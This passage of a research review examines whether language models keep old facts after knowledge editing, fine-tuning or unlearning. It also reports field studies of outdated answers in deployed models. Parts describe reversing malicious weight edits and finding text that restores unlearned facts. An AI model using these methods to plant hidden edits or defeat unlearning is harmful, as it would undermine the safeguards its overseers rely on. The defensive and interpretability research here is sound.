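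They tried three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) then gave the old answer to questions from CounterFact. On the plain prompt, all five methods made the new answer more probable than the old one in at least 98% of cases.

| Method | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
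|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates overstate how often edits fail in general, because the researchers edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept the cases where an edited model had returned to its old answer. But they didn't use fine-tuning or AlphaEdit to select the cases, and models updated by those methods often reverted too. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) gave the old answer in 65% of the cases that opened with a question.

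The opening question is a verification question about the old answer, but the model then completes a sentence and never has to reply yes or no. Davidson and colleagues' models kept accepting old answers even when they reasoned first, and the question they were given named the old answer. If naming the old answer makes a model more likely to recall it, that could help explain this result.

#### Tracing the reversal

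To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model twice, once on the plain prompt and once with the opening text. They then copied one token's residual stream at one layer from the second run into the first and checked how the answer changed. The residual stream is a vector the model keeps for each token, and every layer adds its output to it.

Copying the state at the last token of the subject mattered mostly in the early layers, where it made the new answer less likely. Copying the state at the last token of the prompt mattered in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one. Something in the later layers was therefore bringing the old answer to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

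The researchers looked for the source with the "logit lens", which treats an internal vector $x$ as if it were the model's final state and converts it into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token} \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U x)_{\text{token}}$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the final state into logits. By this measure, the feed-forward parts of the layers made the old answer less likely, while some attention parts in later layers made it much more likely. When the researchers switched off selected late attention layers, the copied state no longer put the old answer ahead.

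They then switched off every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's average probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, and the new answer's rose by 3 to 14. The old answer was still more probable than the new one in all six combinations, so these heads contribute to the reversal but don't fully explain it.

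Splitting each head's output matrix into simpler components gave similar results. The components that mattered most for the old answer decoded to that answer far more often than to the new one, though for many heads they did so in fewer than half the cases. At the high end, for one head in the last layer of Llama 3, the old answer was among the five most likely tokens in 73% of cases and the new answer in under 2%. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had picked the components that raised the old answer's probability. Removing the top tenth of these components lowered the old answer's probability by 8 to 13 points.

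Xie and colleagues interpret these heads as containing the original knowledge. But attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and in all three kinds of opening text an earlier token names or describes the old answer, so the heads may just be copying it. One control would be to open with a third name, such as "Is Barack Obama the President of the U.S.?", and count how often the model then answers "Obama". If it did so as often as it answers "Biden", the reversal would be little evidence of what the weights still contain.

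A smaller experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about particular people or things, then searched for a string of text that made it answer again. Removing the corresponding components cut the probability of the forgotten answer from 54% to 29%. The search used the answer as its target, but the string did not have to contain it.

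### Recovering the old answer from edited weights

Two studies recovered old answers without naming them in the prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, wanted to undo malicious edits using only the edited model, with no copy of the original weights and no knowledge of which fact had changed. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

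$$W' = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to one of the model's weight matrices, and the added matrix has to be large for the model to give the new answer. The researchers therefore guessed that the edit would dominate the few largest components of the edited weight matrix, and they rebuilt that matrix without them. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several components.

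| Model (ROME edits) | Pieces removed | Output matches the original model | Output is still the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the largest pieces cannot add the name of a city or a company to the model, so any old answer that comes back must come from the remaining weights. But the score only measures whether the next token matches the original model's output, which often was not the old fact. After an edit that moved the headquarters of the Hellenic Army to Glasgow, the repaired model recovered the old fact and answered "Athens, Greece". For "Last Comic Standing was released on", both the original and the repaired model wrote "DVD in the US on", which counts as a match even though neither named the television network. In other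 cases the repaired model lost the edit without regaining the old fact. It said the singer Doug Paisley was a citizen of the United States, while the original model had said Canada.

Other kinds of edit were usually harder to reverse. The best match for MEMIT was 55% on Qwen 2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit on Llama 3 reached 64%, but only after the researchers removed 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix. AlphaEdit makes its changes in directions that other facts barely use, so the changes don't stand out among the largest pieces.

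Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, and used it for thousands of edits. The goal was to make the old answer more likely than the new one while removing few entries and otherwise changing the model little. They then tested the mask on edits not used in training. Before masking, the old answer was more likely than the new one in at most 7% of cases.

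| Method and model | Entries removed | Old answer ahead of new | Top prediction matches the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The last column is the better evidence because the model needs information about the particular subject to restore its original prediction. A mask that merely weakened every edit would be enough to put many old answers ahead of the new ones.

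Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress old facts without overwriting them. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and attention in later layers responded to this larger signal. The feed-forward parts of those layers behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the excess attention. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%. The researchers call the masked weights necessary for editing, which is a little too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked.

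Late attention seems to carry the new answer in this study and the old answer in Xie and colleagues' study. Both could be true if late attention passes on whichever answer has the stronger signal earlier in the text. That would be the new answer in a plain prompt, and the old answer when the prompt includes the old name.

Wen and Zhang, by contrast, had concluded that ROME erases the old answer, because that answer didn't come back when later training weakened the edit. The results are compatible because ordinary training disturbs the edit in arbitrary ways and the model drifts to a third answer, whereas the mask and the decomposition remove the edit's own contribution. It is also not very surprising that old facts survive a method that changes only one layer or a handful of layers. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, and neither study tried to reverse it.

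### Facts that fade during ordinary fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the evidence comes from facts that a model stops recalling after it learns other, unrelated facts. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues described earlier, such forgotten facts kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained. For each fact, the share kept is

$$\frac{\log P_{\text{now}} - \log P_{\text{before}}}{\log P_{\text{learned}} - \log P_{\text{before}}}$$

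where each $P$ is the probability of one sentence stating the fact: now, before the model learned it, and just after. Suppose learning raised the log-probability from −40 to −10. Keeping 69% of the gain would leave it at −19.3. The sentence would be about 11,000 times less likely than when the model had just learned it, but still almost a billion times more likely than before.

Of the models' 327 wrong answers about these facts, 69% contained material from a fact that came later in the sequence. This looks more like competition between facts than erasure. How well an early fact survived depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught the later ones. After ten later facts, the model correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact if the later training had repeated single statements, and 44 to 48% if it had used varied examples. How the researchers taught the first fact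 made no clear difference.

Part of the 69% may come from the format of the statements rather than the particular facts. All the repeated statements used the same two formats, so later training could keep any sentence in those formats fairly likely. Comparing the forgotten statements with similar ones the model had never learned would show how much of the 69% comes from the format. O'Neill and colleagues point out that they used one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the answers. They also did not contradict any of the facts they tracked, so the result is only indirect evidence about what happens to an old answer when the model learns a new fact that contradicts it.

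#### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied "spurious forgetting", in which a model stops showing knowledge it still has. They trained a small transformer on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined. The new data could not have taught the model those facts again, so they must have survived the collapse.

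A simplified model explains why. Each fact has a key $k$, which represents its subject and relation, and the network turns the key into a hidden state $h = W_1k$. All keys share a common part of strength $\alpha$. When the network trains on $n$ new facts, the state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}(k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. For unrelated facts, the overlap $k_b \cdot k_a$ is about $\alpha$, the same for every old fact. All the old states therefore move together, toward the region of the new answers. The old facts lose to those answers, but the differences between the old facts survive. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the common shift starts to hurt its predictions, and because the network normalises the length of its hidden states,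 training reverses the shift. Small changes specific to each fact keep building up meanwhile, and they cause the slow decline.

The researchers tested this by subtracting the common part of the change from the transformer's logits. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, on new facts and tracked CounterFact facts it already knew. When the new facts gave invented people random employers and cities, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When the new facts named the manufacturers of real products, recall never recovered on its own. In both cases, removing the largest rank-one piece from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random piece of the same size had no effect. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary fine-tuning can hide old facts without destroying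 them, though it comes from a single small model, and removing the largest piece also loses some of the new facts.

Palit and colleagues chose new facts about other subjects, with answers that the old facts didn't use. Their equation suggests that an old fact should behave differently when the new fact contradicts it. "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Drelmavine" has the same subject and relation as the old sentence, so the two keys are identical and their overlap is 1 instead of $\alpha$. The update then acts at full strength on the old fact's own state, and training does not reverse this fact-specific kind of change. On this reading, a contradicting fact should do more lasting damage to recall of the old answer than an unrelated one.

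A verification question also contains the old name, so its key is different and presumably overlaps less with the training sentence. The damage should therefore be smaller. A common shift toward drug names also would not favour "no" over "yes". This fits the multi-verse state, but nobody has measured these overlaps in a model whose facts have changed.

### Can a model tell which answer is newer?

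A model that retains both answers might still choose correctly if it could tell which one it had learned last. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found that activations contain roughly this information. They took questions about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a meaningless alias such as "sjdhf", and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) on one group after another.

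The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including people left out of the probe's training data. Training on an early group again moved that group to the recent end, so a group's position on the line does not show when the model was first trained on its names. More training also moved a group in that direction. After 30 further epochs on all the groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple differences in the size of the activations or the model's confidence did not account for the result.

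When fine-tuned on examples from a two-stage version of the experiment, the model also learned to report this information, naming the right stage for 80% of aliases not in those examples. So a model could in principle prefer the newer of two answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models use the signal without such training, and they left the study of contradicting facts to future work.

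One of their side experiments suggests that the signal may be weak when a fact changes. In the main experiment, each person appeared in only one training stage, so the probe only had to identify the stage in which a name appeared. When a fact changes, its subject appears both before and after the change, so the model has to identify the stage of each statement. The researchers tested a situation closer to this by putting every person in both stages, with different questions in each. Probes then identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and further mixed training removed the signal completely.

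The old answer might be easier to date. Hoibalbali appears only in the first phase of training and Drelmavine only in the second, so a probe might well separate the two names. If a probe could separate them in a model that accepts both, the model would contain the information it needs but not be using it. Real answers would be harder to date, since text from every period mentions Boris Johnson.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

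A model can also fail to use the *new* answer, even when it can recall it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly didn't know. One fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The models recalled at least 97% of such facts. When a question required combining two of them, such as which drug targets a gene expressed in the embryo, the models were right only 5 to 18% of the time.

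The researchers suspected that the models had stored the facts in layers that the reasoning doesn't use. While a model processed the chained question, they copied its internal state for the entity in the question from one layer to another. This added no outside information. The table shows accuracy on biomedical chains for the Qwen 2.5 models, with the copy made at the most effective layers.

| Parameters | No change | Prompted to reason step by step | State copied from an unrelated fact | Own state copied |
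|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 billion | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7 billion | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Copying states from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. The scores are upper limits, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the best layers, and a wide search will sometimes succeed by luck. The results from copying unrelated states suggest that luck or general disturbance explains a small part of the gain. The largest model also achieved most of the gain by reasoning in words, so copying states matters less for that model.

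A training method based on the same idea is stronger evidence, because it needs no search when the model answers. Dai and colleagues added a term to the fine-tuning loss that pulls the entity's state in a middle layer toward its state in a later one. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, and recall stayed as good as before. Ordinary fine-tuning had already stopped improving, because once a model recalls the facts, its loss is close to zero and little gradient remains to move them elsewhere.

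Rejecting an old answer may require a similar step. To answer "no" to "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?", a model has to retrieve Drelmavine early enough to compare the two names. Dai and colleagues did not replace any facts, but someone could use their method on a multi-verse model. They would copy the state for the disease from the recall question, where it leads to "Drelmavine", into the verification question. If the answer changed to "no", and copying the state for some other disease had no such effect, then the new fact was in the model but had not reached the comparison. If the answer was still "yes", the model might not be applying the rule that there is only one cure, or it might be starting from the name Hoibalbali and never retrieving the facts it has stored about the disease.

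## Observations of deployed models whose facts have changed

Companies rarely disclose what text their models trained on, or in what order, so researchers study deployed models by asking them about real-world facts that have changed. Most of these studies use recall questions, which don't test whether a model would still confirm the old answer.

### Song charts

To see whether the multi-verse state appears outside their own fine-tuned models, Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash verification questions about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States. They sampled 50 chart positions per year and asked whether a certain song held a certain rank in a certain week. Some questions named a wrong song that held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. Others named a random song from the top ten. As far as the researchers know, the models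 did not search the web.

Both models rejected songs from neighbouring weeks less often than random songs. The difference was largest one week away and faded toward five weeks. The researchers plot the rejection rates without listing them, but they also report a logistic regression on 14,950 answers per model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{year}} \cdot \text{year} + \beta_{\text{ranked}} \cdot R + \gamma_k$$

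Here $p$ is the probability that the model rejects the wrong song, $R$ is 1 if that song held the same rank in another week and 0 if it was chosen at random, and $\gamma_k$ adjusts for the distance of $k$ weeks. The estimate of $\beta_{\text{ranked}}$ is −0.54 for GPT 5.4 and −0.47 for Gemini 3 Flash, each with a standard error of 0.04. Both estimates correspond to about 40% lower odds of a correct rejection when $R = 1$.

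For example, if a model rejects 80% of random songs when $\gamma_k$ is zero, the coefficients imply these rejection rates for songs from other weeks.

| When the wrong song held the rank | GPT 5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks earlier | 74% | 82% |
| 3 weeks earlier | 71% | 78% |
| 1 week earlier | 62% | 67% |
| 1 week later | 67% | 65% |
| 3 weeks later | 75% | 76% |
| 5 weeks later | 83% | 81% |

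The regression uses the same week adjustments for both kinds of wrong song, so it doesn't directly test whether the difference between them peaks at one week; the evidence for that peak comes from the plot.

Davidson and colleagues call the result a residual multi-verse pattern, by analogy with their experiment on invented facts. The analogy is weak, because no fact in this test was replaced. The song that ranked third last week will always have ranked third that week, so a model that gets the week wrong has confused two dated facts that are both still true. Also, if an old answer had survived an update, the model should mainly accept songs from earlier weeks. GPT 5.4 leans that way, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted the following week's song at least as readily as the previous week's.

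Charts from consecutive weeks are also similar. A song at number three one week is often at number two or four the next, so the false statement is nearly true, whereas a random top-ten song may be further from the stated rank. A fairer comparison would use a wrong song that was one place away in the same week.

Models can accept two contradictory answers even when the fact has not changed. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. From these rates, Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would accept both a correct and a wrong score for the same game 10% of the time. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon, so these figures describe an earlier generation.

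### Provinces and office-holders

Vietnam's administrative reform is a much clearer case of replaced facts. On 1 July 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. A ward belongs to one province at a time, and official tables link the old units to the new ones. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on this reform. Its main experiments used recall questions, such as which province a ward is in, and gave the models no search or documents.

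The first test identified which models knew about the reform. A model passed if it gave only the new province for at least half of the questions that mentioned the reform. Twenty models passed, including GPT-6 and several recent Claude models. When the same questions did not mention the reform or a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question was enough to make six models give only the new province every time.

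So these models had learned the new answer but usually didn't give it, unlike models in the multi-verse state. In their main experiments, Phan and Nguyen did not ask the models whether the old province was correct, so it is unclear whether models that gave the new one would still have confirmed the old.

The old answer is defensible in some cases, because the questions named districts that no longer exist, which could suggest that the user is asking about the old provinces. When the questions instead used ward names that are valid today and left out the district, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85 to 93% of the names that had also existed before the reform. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82%, so the wording doesn't explain its errors.

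Where the date appears also affects the answer. Many deployed systems put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province at least 68% of the time. Seven of eight models never gave only the old province when reasoning was on and the question itself included "as of".

A smaller conflict appears in older facts about office-holders. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four open-weight models, without search, on 8,746 changes between 2010 and 2024 in positions that one person holds at a time. They compared the probabilities of the old and new names as answers to a recall question. In 4.1 to 10.3% of the cases where a model could produce the new name when the question included a date, the old name was more probable in the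 plain question and the new name was more probable in the dated one. A short date prefix restored the new name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts, which is partly expected because the researchers had selected cases where a date helped.

In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. This would make sense if the amount of text about the new officeholder matters, since a person who took office in 2012 had years of coverage before training ended, while one who took office just before then had little. For even later changes, a model may not know the new name, and Hossain and colleagues exclude those cases.

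*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates these situations by comparing the date of each change with the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so the training data could not have shown who succeeded him. The model also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The correct answer, Luis Enrique, became coach after the cutoff, but Tuchel had left before it, so missing data alone doesn't explain the model's answer.

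However, a single cutoff date is only a rough guide. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. A model's training data may include plenty of text about one change and almost none about another from the same month.

### Medical conclusions and retracted papers

Medical knowledge is harder to test, because a new study often qualifies an old conclusion instead of refuting it. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 512 questions on which Cochrane reviews of clinical research had changed their conclusions. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review found too little evidence to say, but a 2019 review found that they may help.

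Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered questions from memory by choosing "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", a format close to a verification question. They chose the outdated label for 32.0 to 40.6% of the questions. Random guessing among the three labels would select it about 33% of the time, so these rates are weak evidence that the models had retained the old conclusions.

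Six of the eight models matched the old labels better than the new ones, though by at most 4.8 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, while Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by 7.4 points. These differences are hard to interpret because "Not enough information" was the right label for 237 questions before the change and 160 after it. A model that often chose that label would match the old labels better even if it had retained nothing from the reviews.

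OLMo 2, one of the models in the study, has public training text, and the titles of older reviews generally appear in it more often than those of newer ones. Vladika and colleagues suggest this is because older findings have had more time to spread across the web.

Retracted papers are a useful case because journals publish notices that explicitly invalidate them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, well before the models' cutoffs. The models wrongly answered no for 82 to 88% of these papers. They almost never labeled a valid paper as retracted, so the retractions they did identify probably reflect something they had learned.

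This suggests that publishing a retraction often isn't enough to change a model's answers. But those answers frequently cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title and abstract, so they may have been based on the supplied text rather than on anything learned in training. Thelwall could not check how often the retraction notices appeared in the training data, and he did not ask whether the papers' findings were true.

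*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines. Each prompt contained the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9% into its recommendations. Most of these failures probably did not come from the model keeping an old answer. In the paper's main test model, which has 4 billion parameters, only 5.9% of responses kept outdated content, and the model could have copied that content from the prompt.

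### Old interfaces and library versions in generated code

Programming libraries often replace one function with another, as when PyTorch replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, gave seven models 28,125 unfinished pieces of real code and checked whether the completions used the current function or the deprecated one, which the library's developers advise against using. The models had no up-to-date documentation, so they had to rely on recall. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of deprecated use in that study at 25 to 38%.

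Library documentation usually marks outdated functions as deprecated, so the old fact is explicitly invalidated here too, but code that uses these functions remains common. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses. The surrounding code also affected the results. The old function may sometimes be the right choice because the project uses an older version of the library.

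In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks and asked them to state which version of each library to install. The versions the models chose lagged 9 to 31 months behind their training cutoffs. Among the tasks where a model specified versions, 37 to 56% included at least one version with a known security flaw. In 72 to 91% of cases, the flaw was public before the model's cutoff.

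The models chose software versions with published warnings, and models from different companies chose many of the same ones. This could easily happen if their training data contained many code examples with those version numbers and few that mentioned the flaws. Choosing an old version differs somewhat from stating an outdated fact, because users can still install the old version.

A model can fail to use new information without going back to the old. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models prompts describing library changes, 270 in all, that were made after the cutoffs of most widely used models. When the generated code failed to adopt a change, it used the old interface in only 16.4% of cases. More often, it left out the new interface.

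### Four explanations for the same answer

When a deployed model gives or confirms an old answer, the cause could lie in any of the following, alone or together.

| Possible cause | What happened in training | What the field studies add |
|---|---|---|
| Missing new data | The model saw little or no text with the new answer | Unlikely where adding a date brings out the new answer, as it often did for Vietnamese provinces |
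| More frequent old data | Far more text gave the old answer than the new one | Consistent with the counts of medical reviews in OLMo 2's training text |
| Order of training | The model saw the new answer early and the old one again later | None of these studies could observe or vary the order |
| Failed invalidation | The model learned the new answer but did not infer that the old one was false | Hard to isolate, because real text often says that the old answer has expired |

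The Vietnamese result could reflect how often the training text gives each answer, rather than a failure to draw an inference. Suppose 900 training sentences place a ward in its old province and 100 place it in the new one, and most don't mention a date. A model that predicts this text perfectly would give the old province a probability of 0.90. If recent dates usually appear with the new province, adding a recent date to the question would lead the model to answer with the new province.

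Training order could strengthen or weaken this effect. In Zhao and Zhu's small models, training on records in chronological order favoured the most recent facts. A commercial developer might shuffle old and new text together, or finish training on a carefully chosen collection that happens to be older. Two models trained on the same sentences in different orders could therefore give different answers.

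It is hard to tell whether the deployed models in these studies kept an old fact despite training on text that rejects it, because nobody has counted how many such sentences their training data contained. News about the Vietnamese reform presumably said that the old provinces had ceased to exist, and retraction notices say that a paper has been withdrawn. If a model still confirms the old answer, its training data may have contained too few of these statements, training on them may have left the old answer intact, or the model may have failed to connect them with the question.
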